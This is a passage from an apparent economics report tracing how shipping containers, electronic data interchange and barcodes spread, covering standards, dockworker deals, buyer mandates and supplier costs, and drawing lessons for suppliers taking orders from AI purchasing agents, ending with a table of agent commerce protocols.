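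A factory that packed its goods in one shipping line's container had to wait for space on that line's ships and could send the goods only to ports the line served. Frontier Economics' *The development of shipping containers* points out that incompatibility also made investment riskier, because a ship built for one container size was hard to sell to a company that used another. But some companies wanted incompatibility, including the New York Central Railroad, which used its own boxes partly so that customers could not send their freight on the rival Pennsylvania Railroad.

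American companies began discussing a standard in 1958 at the urging of the US Navy, which worried about supplying troops with incompatible ships and boxes. Engineers argued for years over the thickness of the end walls, which mattered to railways but not to ship lines, and over the corner fittings, because several lines each wanted everyone to adopt their own. In 1961 the Federal Maritime Board settled on boxes eight feet wide and high and 10, 20, 30 or 40 feet long, and announced that only container ships designed for these sizes could receive construction subsidies.

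The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) then took up the question. Rua (2014), in *Diffusion of Containerization*, counts six years of negotiations before ISO approved a standard in 1967. Other accounts give dates from 1964 to 1968, mainly because ISO agreed on the standard in pieces. It accepted the sizes in 1964 and the rules on strength and lifting in 1965, and published its main document on dimensions in January 1968. McLean took no part in the talks, but Sea-Land let anyone use its patents on corner fittings and locks without charge, and a modified version of its design became the standard. Neither Sea-Land's 35-foot length nor Matson's 24-foot length became a standard size.

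Levinson considers this variety of boxes the biggest barrier to the growth of container shipping. The timing is consistent with his view, since container services between the United States and Europe began in 1966 and most of Western Europe had a container port within five years of the standard. But Sea-Land crossed the Atlantic in 1966 with boxes of a non-standard length, so a determined company could expand overseas without full agreement on a standard.

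A large first customer also helped. In 1967 McLean won a contract to supply American troops in Vietnam. The military paid for the round trip, so the ships could carry other cargo on the way home. From 1968 they carried televisions and stereos from Japan.

### Ports, railways, customs and insurers

Once containers had proved successful, ports competed to attract the ship lines. Rua cites an estimate that American shipowners, terminal companies and ports spent $7.5 billion on the change to containers from 1968 to 1973. Many old ports lost their trade. Newark and Oakland took business from New York and San Francisco, and Tilbury and Felixstowe took it from London and Liverpool. In 1965, ships bound for Australia loaded at any of 11 European ports, but by 1972 the whole trade went through three.

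European railways feared being left out. In 1967 the railways of 11 countries formed a joint company, Intercontainer, to carry containers across the continent, and eight more joined later. Truckers had less to change because a truck needed little more than a chassis that fitted the container.

Customs offices had to decide how to treat foreign containers, which are themselves imports. Under a convention signed in Geneva in May 1956, participating countries agreed to admit containers duty-free if they left within three months. Insurers lowered their prices as theft and damage fell. Insurance on imports from Australia to Europe fell from £0.24 a ton in 1965 to £0.04 in 1970–71, according to figures from the consultancy McKinsey collected by Bernhofen and colleagues.

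Containers could sometimes reach places that had not adapted to them. Bernhofen and colleagues found photographs of containers being lowered onto modified rowing boats in the Comoros Islands, which had no container port. The boats served as an adapter, though presumably a much slower one than a container terminal.

### The dockworkers' agreements

Dockworkers' unions, which could shut down a port, expected containers to eliminate thousands of jobs. When other American ship lines tried to follow Sea-Land in the late 1950s, the unions resisted. After repeated strikes on both coasts, employers agreed in the early 1960s to pay workers whom the new technology displaced.

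*Why Containerization Didn't Reduce Ocean Shipping Costs, At First* (Bridgman, 2021) describes the terms employers agreed with dockworkers. On the Pacific Coast, employers agreed in 1960 to pay union members in exchange for looser work rules. The agreement did not mention containers, but it set a precedent for sharing the gains from higher productivity. A new contract raised the payments in 1966, and another added a guaranteed income in 1972. From 1966, employers in New York paid enrolled dockworkers for at least 1,400 hours a year, even if there was less work.

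The unions had a strong position because a single union represented the dockworkers on each coast, so a shipping line could not avoid it by using another port on that coast. Opening a competing port nearby is also very hard.

### Regulators and freight contracts

American regulators controlled what a railway or trucking company could charge. The Chicago and North Western Railway began carrying containers between Chicago and Milwaukee in 1930, but gave up the next year because the Interstate Commerce Commission rejected its flat rate for a container. The lack of a flat rate was a problem for containers generally, because their advantage is that the carrier can treat every box alike, whatever is in it.

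Congress loosened these controls long after the ports had changed. The Staggers Rail Act of 1980 let railways negotiate contracts with individual shippers, which the commission had long treated as unlawful discrimination. The Motor Carrier Act of the same year eased the limits on truckers. The Shipping Act of 1984 let ocean carriers offer service contracts, in which a customer promises a minimum amount of cargo over a period in return for an agreed rate and level of service. Also in 1984, the shipping line American President Lines began running regular trains between Los Angeles and Chicago with containers stacked two high.

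Containers had spread widely under the old rules, but the rules probably made it harder for companies to sell a single journey by sea and land at a negotiated price, which was much of what McLean had wanted.

### Countries built ports quickly, but firms switched slowly

Rua recorded when each of 145 countries opened its first container port and collected trade data for 684 ports. Half the countries had a container port within 20 years of the Ideal-X's voyage, and almost 90% had one by 1983. By earlier estimates, freight railways took 79 years to reach half the countries studied, cars took 44, air freight took 42 and trucks took 35.

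The comparison slightly exaggerates how unusual the speed of container adoption was, because a country counts as an adopter once it has one container port, and newer technologies have tended to spread faster anyway. But the 20 years include the decade when containers were hardly used outside the United States and Australia. Counting from 1966, half the countries had a container port after about ten years.

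Apart from the first few, most countries built their first container port when over 60% of their trade partners, weighted by trade, already had one. This figure doesn't estimate the critical mass, because any country that adopts late will do so after most of its partners, whether or not it was waiting for them. Better evidence that partners influenced the timing comes from the poorer countries that adopted early, such as Nigeria, Peru, Ecuador and the Ivory Coast, all of which traded heavily with the first adopters.

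#### Rua's model

Rua explains the pattern with a model in which exporters choose how to ship and each country decides whether to build a port. Containers cost an exporter less per ton than breakbulk but carry a higher fixed cost, for example for new warehousing and stock-keeping systems. In simplified form, if containers save s dollars a ton and add F dollars a year in fixed costs, an exporter gains by using them when it ships more than

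F/s

tons a year. With F = $50,000 and s = $20, only firms that ship over 2,500 tons switch. If the fixed cost falls to $20,000, firms that ship over 1,000 tons switch too. Use therefore grows gradually, from the largest exporters to smaller ones, even after the port is open.

A country builds a port when the fees it expects to collect cover the cost:

Σ ρᵏ(φ − ω)Tₖ > Γ.

Here Tₖ is the container trade expected in year k, φ and ω are the fee and running cost per unit of trade, ρ is the discount factor, and Γ is the cost of building the port. Tₖ includes only trade with countries that also have a container port, so each new port gives other countries more reason to build one. The United States could start alone because its domestic trade was large enough to pay for the ports, which in the earlier model of critical mass means that its stand-alone gain covered the cost.

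Fixed costs fell for several reasons. Until the standard, a firm that exported in Sea-Land's containers and received parts in Matson's could not reuse one for the other. Firms also had to return empty containers quickly and then wait for new ones, and one large user complained that its returning empties sometimes passed incoming empties on the road. Leasing companies expanded in the 1970s and made containers easier to get. Carriers at first took only full containers, so a small manufacturer had to store goods until it could fill one. Services that combined several firms' goods in one container appeared in the 1980s, though they were infrequent and expensive at first. Computerised logistics and competition among logistics companies lowered costs further.

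Rua tested the model on 74 countries. An increase of one standard deviation in the share of a country's trading partners with container ports was associated with a rise of over 210% in the fraction of the country's trade that travelled in containers. Cause and effect could run both ways, since heavy container use in one country may persuade its partners to build ports. Using the partners' adoption five years earlier reduces this problem and gives a coefficient about 40% as large, but still clearly positive. Neighbouring countries had no special influence once Rua accounted for trade, which suggests that countries were not simply copying those nearby.

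#### How much cargo went into containers

Container use grew much faster in some countries than in others. Bernhofen and colleagues estimate that Britain shipped about 20% of its suitable trade in containers in 1967 and 80% by 1973. Japan's share rose from 20% in 1970 to over 80% in the late 1970s. These figures are higher than Rua's averages partly because they cover two leading adopters and exclude goods that did not fit in a container.

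Many exporters still don't use containers. Coşar and Demir (2018), in *Shipping inside the Box*, studied the customs records of 27,241 Turkish exporters for 2013. Containers carried 41% by weight of Turkey's seaborne exports of general cargo, which excludes oil, ore and grain, and 46% of America's. Some of the rest, such as cars, travels on specialised ships. But about a third of the Turkish exporters never used a container, and differences between firms explained more of the variation in container use than product or destination. Larger firms, larger shipments and longer distances all made containers more likely. A firm that still ships breakbulk after sixty years may therefore have good reason to, and adoption can be complete without every firm using containers.

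### Freight prices did not fall at first

In the 1960s, the Port of New York Authority estimated that shipping beer from Newark to Miami cost $4 a ton as breakbulk cargo and 25 cents a ton in containers. If carriers had passed on savings of that size, import prices should have fallen noticeably.

Bridgman looked for this effect in American import data from 1965 to 1973. The Census Bureau and the Tariff Commission had recorded the value of a sample of imports at the foreign port and their value on arrival in the United States, which included freight and insurance. Goods worth $100 abroad and $110 on arrival had a freight cost of 10%. By this measure, the average freight cost fell from 10% in 1965 to 6.7% in 1973, but most of the fall came between 1965 and 1966, before containers had spread in foreign trade. Between 1967 and 1970, the share of New York's general cargo that travelled in containers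 rose from 14% to 31%, while freight costs stayed flat. Goods well suited to containers, such as clothing, became little or no cheaper to ship.

The data include air and land freight as well as sea freight, which could hide some changes in sea freight, although about two-thirds of imports by value came by water. They also exclude some of what containers improved, such as inland transport and speed. For example, the journey time between Europe and Australia fell from 70 days to 34.

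Bridgman argues that dockworkers captured much of the gain. In New York, the tonnage handled per hour of work rose by 38% from 1966 to 1970 and by 136% from 1966 to 1975. In a perfectly competitive market, labour cost per ton would have fallen in proportion. Wages per ton fell almost that much at first, but the guaranteed income and other benefits offset most of the saving.

| New York, adjusted for goods prices | 1966–70 | 1966–75 |
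|---|---|---|
| Fall in labour cost per ton predicted from productivity | 27% | 58% |
| Actual fall in wages per ton | 22% | 45% |
| Actual fall in total labour cost per ton | 11% | 14% |

When adjusted for the value of exports instead, total labour cost had fallen 33% by 1975, which is a larger fall but still well short of the prediction.

The explanation fits New York better than the Pacific Coast, where, by Bridgman's own figures, total labour cost per ton fell by about 37% between 1966 and 1970, roughly as much as expected from the change in productivity. Labour was also only part of the cost. Ports had to pay for cranes and land, shipping lines had to replace their fleets, and the oil shocks of the 1970s made sailing more expensive.

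American freight costs fell by only 0.3 percentage points between 1967 and 1973, then by a further 2.4 points by 1988. Bridgman attributes much of the later fall to containers, because the compensation schemes shrank as the original workers retired and new ones did not qualify. The new freight laws of 1980 and 1984 may also explain part of it. Coşar and Demir estimate that in 2013 containers cut the variable cost of shipping by 16 to 22% at the median distance between countries.

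### How much trade grew

Bernhofen and colleagues found large gains in trade despite the flat freight prices. They followed trade in about 500 product groups among 157 countries from 1962 to 1990, and compared pairs of countries that both had container facilities with pairs that did not. Among 22 industrial countries, trade was 1,240% higher 15 years after both countries had adopted containers. Among all countries, it was 900% higher.

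These numbers are too large to attribute to the container alone. Countries may have built container ports because they expected their trade to grow, and in the worldwide sample, trade between future adopters was already growing faster before they adopted containers. Bernhofen and colleagues advise caution about the cause.

The second method compares trade in goods that fit in containers with trade in goods that don't, within pairs of countries that had both adopted containers. By this measure, containers raised trade by 17.4% among industrial countries and by about 14% worldwide, where the effect took longer to appear. This method is more convincing than the first because other causes of increased trade between two countries would usually affect both kinds of goods. But it leaves out any benefit that both kinds shared, such as better ports and railways, so the total effect could be larger.

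Tariffs are another possible cause. Bridgman notes that the 1967 Kennedy Round trade agreement cut tariffs most on manufactured goods, the same goods that suited containers. From 1967 to 1973 tariffs fell by 5.6 percentage points, compared with 0.3 for freight. The 17.4% estimate allows for changes that affected a product's trade everywhere, which removes some, but perhaps not all, of the tariffs' influence.

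Containers could have increased trade even while freight prices did not change, because exporters gained from faster delivery, less theft and fewer strikes. A measure of freight prices alone would not include these gains.

### What carries over to AI agents

Container adoption had separate timelines for infrastructure, use and price. Counting from 1966, half the countries had built a container port after about ten years. Containers took roughly forty years to reach 70% of the world's general cargo, and American freight costs took about a decade to start falling clearly. For agents, the corresponding measures are how many suppliers have an interface that agents can use, what share of orders goes through it, and whether buyers pay less as a result. Rapid growth in the number of interfaces would be little evidence of progress on the other two measures.

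Infrastructure for agents should take much less time to build than infrastructure for containers did. In 1977 a container crane cost $1.75 million and waterfront land at least $250,000 an acre, and older ports such as San Francisco had little room for containers. A sensor supplier that wants to take orders from agents needs software and some legal work, and it can try both with one customer before offering them to all.

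Incompatible formats should also be less of an obstacle for agents, because a program can translate an order from one message format into another for almost nothing, whereas nobody could cheaply turn a 24-foot box into a 35-foot one. But the container standard specified strength as well as size, so that a shipping line could safely stack other companies' boxes. The equivalent for agents is a credential that a supplier can trust without knowing the buyer, and translation doesn't provide one.

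How quickly exporters adopted containers depended partly on costs inside their own firms, and software does not remove such costs. A manufacturer whose orders are small or irregular may gain too little from agents to justify reorganising its purchasing, just as small exporters could not fill a container. Contracts could also be slow to change, since American law did not let railways negotiate freely with shippers until 24 years after the Ideal-X first sailed with containers.

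The closest parallel between containers and AI agents seems to be bargaining over the gains, though this affected prices more than the pace of adoption. Dockworkers delayed containers with strikes, but once employers agreed to pay them, productivity on New York's docks more than doubled within a decade. Similarly, a marketplace that controls access to many sellers could charge agents a fee, and buyers might then use agents widely without paying less for what they buy. An ordinary sensor supplier has far less power to charge such a fee, because the pump maker can buy from a competitor.

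## History: electronic ordering and barcodes

Containers took decades to spread, partly because they needed cranes and waterfront land. Electronic ordering also spread slowly, though it needed only computers, software and a phone line. Electronic data interchange (EDI) is the exchange of orders, invoices and similar documents between firms' computers in a fixed format. It is the closest precedent for buying through AI agents, because one firm's program places an order and another's processes it.

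### How a purchase order travels

Suppose the pump maker orders its 2,000 sensors by EDI. Its purchasing system stores the order in its own layout, so translation software has to convert it into a standard message. The software follows a map, which an employee or consultant has drawn up to match each field in the purchasing system to a position in the message. In X12, the main American standard, the line for the sensors might read:

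`PO1*1*2000*EA*14.5**VP*PS220~`

The asterisks separate the fields. This is the first item on the order, with a quantity of 2,000, a unit of "each", a price of $14.50 and the vendor's part number, PS220. The supplier needs its own map to turn the message into an entry in its system.

According to the US government's technical standard for EDI, NIST's *Electronic Data Interchange (EDI)* (1996), computers alone normally process these messages, and people step in only for errors, quality checks and special cases. The standard also explains that standards committees leave many fields optional so that one message can serve several industries. Two firms that both use X12 must therefore still agree on which options to use.

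Until the late 1990s, firms mostly sent EDI messages through value-added networks, private companies that stored and traced messages and recovered lost ones. The header of each message identified the sender and the receiver, but not the receiver's network. *EDI Meets the Internet* (Houser, Griffin and Hage, 1996) says that a firm that wanted to reach a partner on another network first had to ask that network to add it to a table. A buyer therefore couldn't immediately send an order to a supplier it had just found on another network.

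When the order arrives, the supplier's computer sends back a message confirming that its format is valid. The supplier then sends a second message accepting the order, rejecting it or proposing changes. Later the supplier sends the shipping notice and the invoice, and the pump maker's computer checks each one against the original order.

American law generally required a signed document for a sale of goods worth $500 or more, and in the 1980s it was unclear whether an electronic message would count. Firms therefore signed a trading partner agreement on paper before they exchanged electronic orders. It typically listed the messages they would use, defined when a message counted as received, and stopped either side from disowning an order because it was electronic.

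EDI had answers to the interface, contract and verification problems that agents now face, but firms had to work out those answers again with every partner. Each organisation set its own rules, so a company that wanted to sell chairs had to find out what each customer required. Houser and colleagues considered this a major limit on growth and hoped that separate EDI agreements would disappear once electronic trade became common.

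### From railways to the internet

EDI began with transport companies, whose paperwork was delaying shipments. According to the University of Texas' *History of EDI*, they formed a committee in 1968 to agree on common formats, and it published its first standard, for railways, in 1975. Other industries then wrote their own. IBM's *Common EDI Standards* dates the grocery and warehousing formats to 1982.

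A firm that sold to several industries would have needed several formats. In 1979 the American National Standards Institute set up the X12 committee to write a common format, according to Oracle's *Sun B2B Suite ASC X12 Protocol Manager User's Guide*. A United Nations body developed an international standard, EDIFACT, whose name it approved in 1986. In January 1995 the members of X12 voted for a plan to align the two, and NIST looked forward to a single family of standards that everyone would use. That single family never emerged, and Information Builders' *A Brief History of Electronic Data Interchange* notes that many companies use one standard or the other, and some use both.

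The internet removed the need for a private network. *MIME-based Secure EDI* (Harding, 2002) describes a way to send EDI by email. The sender signs and encrypts the message, and the receiver returns a signed receipt, so neither can easily deny what it sent or received. *HTTP Transport for Secure EDI* (Moberg, Brooks and colleagues, 2002) adapted the method to the web. This version, called AS2, is still widely used.

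Houser and colleagues put the number of organisations using EDI at 30,000 to 40,000 in January 1996, when the United States had about 6.2 million organisations with employees. Even if every user was American, at most 0.65% of these organisations had adopted EDI twenty years after the railway standard.

But the few firms that used EDI traded a great deal through it. The Boston Consulting Group estimated that American businesses bought $671 billion of goods and services from each other electronically in 1998, $579 billion of it through EDI on private networks, according to InternetNews' *Higher Growth Rates Predicted for B2B E-Commerce*. The U.S. Department of Commerce cited a much lower figure that year, "well over $150 billion". EDI was common among large companies and almost absent among small ones. The department blamed the cost of the private networks, which left many small and medium-sized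 firms using fax and telephone. It said large users often missed much of the possible saving because so many of their trading partners did not use EDI.

Some buyers avoided this problem. General Electric's lighting division used to request quotes for machine parts by posting blueprints to suppliers. This took at least seven days, so it usually asked only two or three firms. In 1996 it began sending the requests over the internet, and suppliers were notified within two hours by email, fax or EDI, whichever they had. The Commerce Department reports that the division's labour costs for purchasing fell by 30%, and its material costs by up to 20% because more suppliers competed. These figures come from General Electric, which sold the software. Still, the division seems to have gained a lot without first persuading its suppliers to adopt EDI.

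### One standard, twelve versions

A common standard can still leave a lot of work to do, as it did in Hong Kong. For *Hong Kong's EDI bandwagon*, Damsgaard and Lyytinen (1997) interviewed people at 19 organisations there in 1994, including banks, shipping lines and government offices.

A large shipping line first asked one container terminal to use EDI in 1988, but the link did not start working until late 1993. By the time of the interviews, 12 of the terminal's 30 customers exchanged EDI messages with it. All 12 used the EDIFACT standard, but each wanted different contents, and some changed their requirements from time to time. The terminal therefore had to maintain 12 set-ups, where one paper form had served everybody. "That is a hell of a job actually," its operations manager said. The terminal also had to record details of each container's movements that it did not need. It accepted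 the extra work mainly to stop the shipping lines from moving to another terminal.

A second terminal developed its system with a major customer and then offered it to others. By acting early, it persuaded the shipping lines to accept the same messages with the same contents, and it reorganised its own work to benefit from them. The first terminal had the same kind of customers and the same standard, but it had waited for its customers to push EDI, so it had to accept whatever each of them asked for.

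Hong Kong also had Tradelink, a service meant for its whole business community, which dated from 1988 and was still struggling almost a decade later. Singapore's government had pushed a similar system, TradeNet, into operation, and the manager of the first terminal wanted Hong Kong's government to do the same. But a private network did succeed in air freight, set up by four airlines that together carried 40–50% of the world's air cargo. It came to coordinate 94% of the air cargo passing through Hong Kong. This fits the theory that a few large firms can start a network even where many small firms could not.

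### Chrysler's savings

Mukhopadhyay, Kekre and Kalathur (1995), in *Business Value of Information Technology*, measured what EDI was worth to Chrysler, a large buyer, using about ten years of records from its assembly centres. They allowed for changes in production volume, model mix, parts complexity and engineering. Better information exchange with suppliers saved about $60 per vehicle. Preparing and sending documents electronically brought the total savings to over $100 per vehicle, or $220 million a year.

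These savings were Chrysler's, but a supplier decides whether to adopt EDI by comparing its own costs and benefits. Even a large gain to the customer affects that decision only if the customer shares it or threatens to leave. American carmakers mostly relied on threats. They required suppliers to use EDI, and some warned that they would stop buying from those that refused. They probably wouldn't have needed to if the benefits had been enough to attract suppliers.

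Carmakers could have afforded to give suppliers more help with the cost of EDI. In the early 1990s, connecting EDI to its other systems could cost a small supplier over $10,000. One year of Chrysler's savings would have paid $10,000 each to 22,000 suppliers.

### Seven suppliers in British Columbia

Iacovou, Benbasat and Dexter (1995), in *Electronic Data Interchange and Small Organizations*, studied what happens to small firms under this kind of pressure. The government of British Columbia planned to buy through EDI by 1996. In the summer of 1993, the researchers interviewed managers at seven of its suppliers, each with fewer than 200 employees. Only two of the seven could already use EDI, although the researchers had tried to find more that could.

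They expected three factors to matter: the benefits managers saw in EDI, the firm's readiness (its money and computer skills), and pressure from customers or competitors. They also distinguished adoption from integration. A firm adopts EDI when it can exchange messages, which might take a few hundred dollars of software on one personal computer. It integrates EDI when it changes its other systems and working practices so that, for example, an incoming order updates the stock records.

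| Supplier | Depends on government sales | Willing to join | Has money and skills | Sees large benefits | Integration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video and print production | No | No | Yes | No | Not expected |
| Office furniture | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Already done |
| Fresh food | Yes | Yes | No | No | Not expected |
| Cleaning chemicals | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Planned |
| Commercial printing | No | No | Yes | No | Not expected |
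| Waste recycling | Yes | Yes | No | No | Not expected |
| Engineering | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Not expected |

Among the five firms without EDI, the ones willing to adopt it were the ones that depended on the government for business. The engineering firm had one full-time worker, two personal computers and no fax machine, but the government was its largest customer, and the firm was keen to join. The two printing and production firms had the necessary computers, but made less than 8% of their sales to the government and saw no reason to adopt EDI. One manager said it would be "a pain in the neck to implement", and worried that it would help smaller competitors win government work on price.

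None of the three dependent firms expected to integrate EDI. The food wholesaler and the recycler planned to receive orders on a separate computer, print them out and process them by hand. Iacovou and colleagues consider such a system no better for the supplier than a fax machine. The supplier would take on a new expense to send the government electronic messages, and would still have the same clerical work.

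The office furniture retailer did much better, although it too had adopted EDI under pressure. The manufacturer that supplied 60% of its purchases had paid for installation, maintenance and training. Software turned the salespeople's office layouts directly into orders, which reduced errors and the need for clerks. The retailer was looking for other partners that used EDI.

Seven firms are too few to estimate how much each factor matters. Five of them were describing what they would do, and the government's system did not exist yet. The three firms that depended on the government were also the three that lacked money and skills, so the interviews can't show whether pressure discourages integration or poor firms can't afford it. The furniture retailer's case suggests the second explanation is closer to the truth, since pressure combined with practical help led to full integration there.

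Paul Hart and Carol Saunders, in *Power and Trust* (1997), suggest why pressure might also do harm. A powerful customer can force a supplier to adopt EDI, but using it more widely means sharing information, such as stock levels and production plans, that the customer could exploit in the next price negotiation. A supplier that has just been threatened has good reason to share as little as possible. On this view, trust affects how much a supplier uses EDI after adopting it.

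### Carrots and sticks

Iacovou and colleagues recommend that buyers help their suppliers rather than threaten them, and cite the retailer Sears, which gave its suppliers training and software worth $3,000. Economists have modelled when a buyer would choose to give such help.

In *Electronic Data Interchange*, Wang and Seidmann (1995) consider one buyer and several competing suppliers with different costs. When a supplier adopts EDI, the buyer gains and the other suppliers lose, because the buyer shifts orders to the adopter and pays it a higher price. If the buyer's benefits are large and adoption is expensive for suppliers, the buyer may do better by subsidising adoption than by mandating it.

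Suppose a supplier's adoption is worth $50,000 a year to the buyer and costs the supplier $30,000. If the supplier earns $40,000 a year from this buyer, the buyer can get it to adopt by threatening to leave. The supplier's profit falls to $10,000, and the buyer keeps the whole $50,000. If the supplier earns only $20,000, it will give up the buyer's business rather than adopt. A subsidy of $15,000 would leave the supplier with $5,000 and the buyer with $35,000, so both would prefer it to parting. The buyer therefore has a reason to help suppliers that would otherwise refuse, while the most dependent ones bear the cost themselves.

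Wang and Seidmann find that the buyer and its final customers may be the only ones to gain from EDI, even with subsidies. The buyer may also prefer that only some suppliers adopt it. This could explain why many companies cut their number of suppliers after introducing EDI, even though EDI had made each supplier cheaper to deal with.

*An Economic Analysis of the Introduction of an Electronic Data Interchange System* (1997) models a manufacturer with two suppliers. The manufacturer penalizes a supplier that hasn't joined the system by buying less from it, and can also pay part of the cost of joining. If one supplier is good with computers, the other may have to join to protect its sales. This can benefit a large supplier but leave a small one worse off than before EDI existed. Under some conditions, harsher penalties hurt both the manufacturer and the supplier that joins second.

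Subsidising one supplier also doesn't make the other join sooner, unless the subsidy changes which of them goes first. This seems to contradict the usual advice, repeated by Iacovou and colleagues, to subsidise early adopters and rely on a bandwagon effect to bring in the rest. But a bandwagon effect requires several buyers, and the model has only one. Its two suppliers don't trade with each other, so the second gains nothing from the first one's adoption.

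### Barcodes

American grocers and food manufacturers created such a market in the 1970s. Without government oversight, they designed the Universal Product Code, the barcode still found on groceries. A central council gave each manufacturer a five-digit number, and the manufacturer added five digits for each product. *Upstream, Downstream* (Basker and Simcoe, 2020) describes how the code spread.

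The designers expected shops to get most of the benefit and manufacturers to bear significant costs. Manufacturers took part anyway, partly because they feared that each large chain would otherwise demand its own symbol. Joining was also fairly cheap. Registration covered all of a firm's products and cost between a few hundred dollars and just over $10,000, depending on the firm's revenue. A manufacturer then had to redesign its labels and sometimes buy better printing equipment. A supermarket with several checkouts paid about $300,000 in 1982 dollars for a scanning system.

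Manufacturers, for whom adoption cost less, moved before stores did. By the middle of 1975, half of the items in a supermarket, by volume, carried barcodes, but only thirty shops were scanning them. A year later, 4,412 manufacturers had registered and there were 78 scanner installations. The council believed that the system would sustain itself once 75% of grocery labels had barcodes and 8,000 supermarkets had scanners. Over 90% of grocery products had barcodes by 1980, but the number of scanners started to grow quickly only around 1981. By 1984 there were about 10,000, in roughly 8% of grocery stores.

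Manufacturers printed barcodes for years before most shops could read them, which was feasible because a barcode costs almost nothing per package once it is on the label. An electronic ordering (EDI) system needs maintenance even when no customer uses it, so a supplier with one would have found it harder to wait for customers to adopt it.

#### Did manufacturers respond to the shops?

Basker and Simcoe matched barcode registrations to census records covering about 779,300 manufacturing firms between 1975 and 1992. They wanted to know whether manufacturers were more likely to register when more of their customers had scanners, but there were no good records of who had scanners outside the grocery trade, so they used an indirect measure. For a maker of canned fruit, for example, they calculated how many firms in other industries that sell through grocery stores, such as salad dressing and tobacco,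 had already registered. If those firms had barcodes, shops had more reason to buy scanners, which made barcodes more useful to the fruit canner.

An increase of one standard deviation in this measure doubled a firm's chance of registering in a given year, from 0.34% to 0.67%. The effect was about 30% smaller after Basker and Simcoe allowed for lasting differences between industries and for each industry's growth. Registrations by nearby firms had no effect, which makes it less likely that manufacturers were copying each other. But the measure is indirect, and a campaign aimed at one type of shop and all its suppliers could produce a similar pattern.

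#### What manufacturers gained

Basker and Simcoe then compared each firm that registered with a firm of similar size and past growth that did not. After registering, firms had 13% higher employment and 10% higher revenue. Employment rose by about 10% in the year of registration and by another 10% over the next two years. The effects were larger when more manufacturers selling through the same shops had registered.

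The sudden jump suggests that many firms registered because a large retailer was about to place orders with them. Basker and Simcoe think it just as likely that having barcodes led to the orders. Either way, a manufacturer without barcodes probably could not have accepted those orders. Some of the growth must also have been business taken from firms that hadn't registered, so the figures don't measure how much the whole economy gained.

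Barcodes did not measurably raise manufacturers' productivity. By contrast, earlier work by Basker found that output per worker in grocery stores rose by 4.5% in the first years after a store installed a scanner. For manufacturers, a barcode was mainly a condition of selling to large shops. By 1992, almost 10% of manufacturers in the top quarter by revenue had registered for barcodes, but less than 2% of those in the bottom half had.

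### Four mandates

General retailers followed the grocers and soon began to require barcodes. Kmart required clothing suppliers to put one on every item from 1983, and Walmart did the same from 1987. Registrations clustered in 1983, and Basker and Simcoe link this to general-merchandise suppliers joining. By then the standard was almost ten years old, printing the code was cheap, and a supplier that met Kmart's requirement could use the same barcodes at every other shop with a scanner.

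Walmart's next large mandate had none of these advantages. In June 2003 it told its 100 largest suppliers to put radio tags on cases and pallets by January 2005. A radio tag is a small chip with an antenna. A reader can detect it without a clear view of it, so a warehouse could record a whole pallet as it passed through a door. But each tag cost tens of cents, and suppliers had to buy one for every case. Early tags also worked badly near metal and liquids, so they couldn't be read reliably on much of what Walmart sells.

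Many suppliers met the demand by sticking tags on the cases bound for Walmart just before they left the warehouse, a practice known as "slap and ship". They got no use from the data, much like the British Columbia suppliers that planned to print out their electronic orders. In 2008 Walmart's warehouse chain, Sam's Club, announced a fee of $2 for each untagged pallet, and a year later cut it to 12 cents. The programme for cases and pallets faded soon afterwards.

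Radio tags didn't succeed at first because they were expensive, didn't yet work well and had few other users. Walmart still had the power over suppliers that it had when it introduced its barcode rule sixteen years earlier. The tags succeeded later on individual items of clothing, where a shop gains more from knowing exactly which sizes it has. Walmart began requiring them on clothing around 2020, when tags cost only a few cents, and extended the rule to other goods in 2022.

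Governments can impose a mandate on both sides of a trade at once. Since 1 January 2019, almost every business established in Italy has had to send its invoices to other Italian businesses and to consumers in a single format through a state computer system, which checks each invoice and passes it to the customer. The law treats an invoice sent any other way as if the seller had never issued it. A business customer can then lose its tax deduction, so customers also had a reason to insist on compliance. The government's main aim was to collect more value-added tax.

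Most of Italy's economy switched to electronic invoicing about a year after parliament passed the law in December 2017. Suppliers to the public sector had already been using the same system since 2014 and 2015. The tax agency also offered free software, relaxed the penalties for the first months and exempted the smallest businesses, the last of which joined in 2024. A plumber could comply by typing the invoice into a web page, but this didn't automate the plumber's bookkeeping or the customer's purchasing.

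Some government mandates take longer. A 1996 American law required health insurers and most doctors and hospitals that bill electronically to use X12 messages. *ANSI ASC X12*, a guide to the standard, says this requirement greatly accelerated adoption. But regulators took four years to write the detailed rules, and Congress then allowed an extension to October 2003.

### Speed and cost in the case of AI agents

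A large buyer that wants its suppliers to accept orders from AI agents could probably get most of them to do so within a year or two. Many would comply in the cheapest way, by having an employee retype the agent's messages into the supplier's system. The agent could then place orders, but it might wait a day for an answer, which is too slow for urgent orders.

AI could remove much of the expense that kept small suppliers at this stage. The food wholesaler in British Columbia planned to print its orders because connecting two computer systems required a specialist. Today's AI models can read an order in almost any layout and enter it into the supplier's own software, and they can write the maps that the Hong Kong terminal had to maintain for 12 customers. If AI does remove that expense, suppliers should move from adoption to integration much faster than they did with EDI. The paper agreements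 may remain an obstacle for longer, since a supplier with 300 customers won't want to negotiate 300 times over who pays when an agent orders the wrong part.

Who pays for the change depends more on the buyer's power over each supplier than on the size of the total gain. Suppliers that depend on one large customer will have to adapt at their own expense, and may gain little beyond keeping the business. But a pump maker that accounts for 3% of a sensor company's sales can't force the company to change, just as the British Columbia government couldn't force its two printing firms. The pump maker will have to share the cost or let its agent order by email.

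## Observation: interfaces and payment systems built for agents, and who uses them

A supplier that takes an agent's order by email doesn't need to build anything, but it can't easily check who sent the order or how much the agent may spend. Since late 2024, AI developers, card networks and retailers have published protocols that would let a seller check both and let an agent complete a purchase on its own. *Poppy vs MCP, A2A, UCP, ACP, TAP*, by the independent tracker poppy.md, compares most of them.

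| Protocol | Backers | Launch | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model Context Protocol (MCP) | Anthropic | November 2024 | How an AI application uses outside tools and data |
| Agent2Agent (A2A) | Google, now the Linux Foundation | April 2025 | Messages between two agents |
| Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) | Google | September 2025 | Proof of what the buyer authorised |
| Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP) | OpenAI and Stripe | September 2025 | Checkout and payment inside an AI application |
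| Trusted Agent Protocol (TAP) | Visa and Cloudflare | October 2025 | Proof of the agent's identity |
| Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) | Google, Shopify and retailers | January 2026 | Shopping, from search to delivery |
| Personal Agent Protocol (Poppy) | Sierra and Meta | October 2026 | A customer's permission for an agent to use an account |
| Personal Agent Consent & Trust Protocol (PACT) | Decagon and Instinct | October 2026 | An agent's identity and its authority from the customer |

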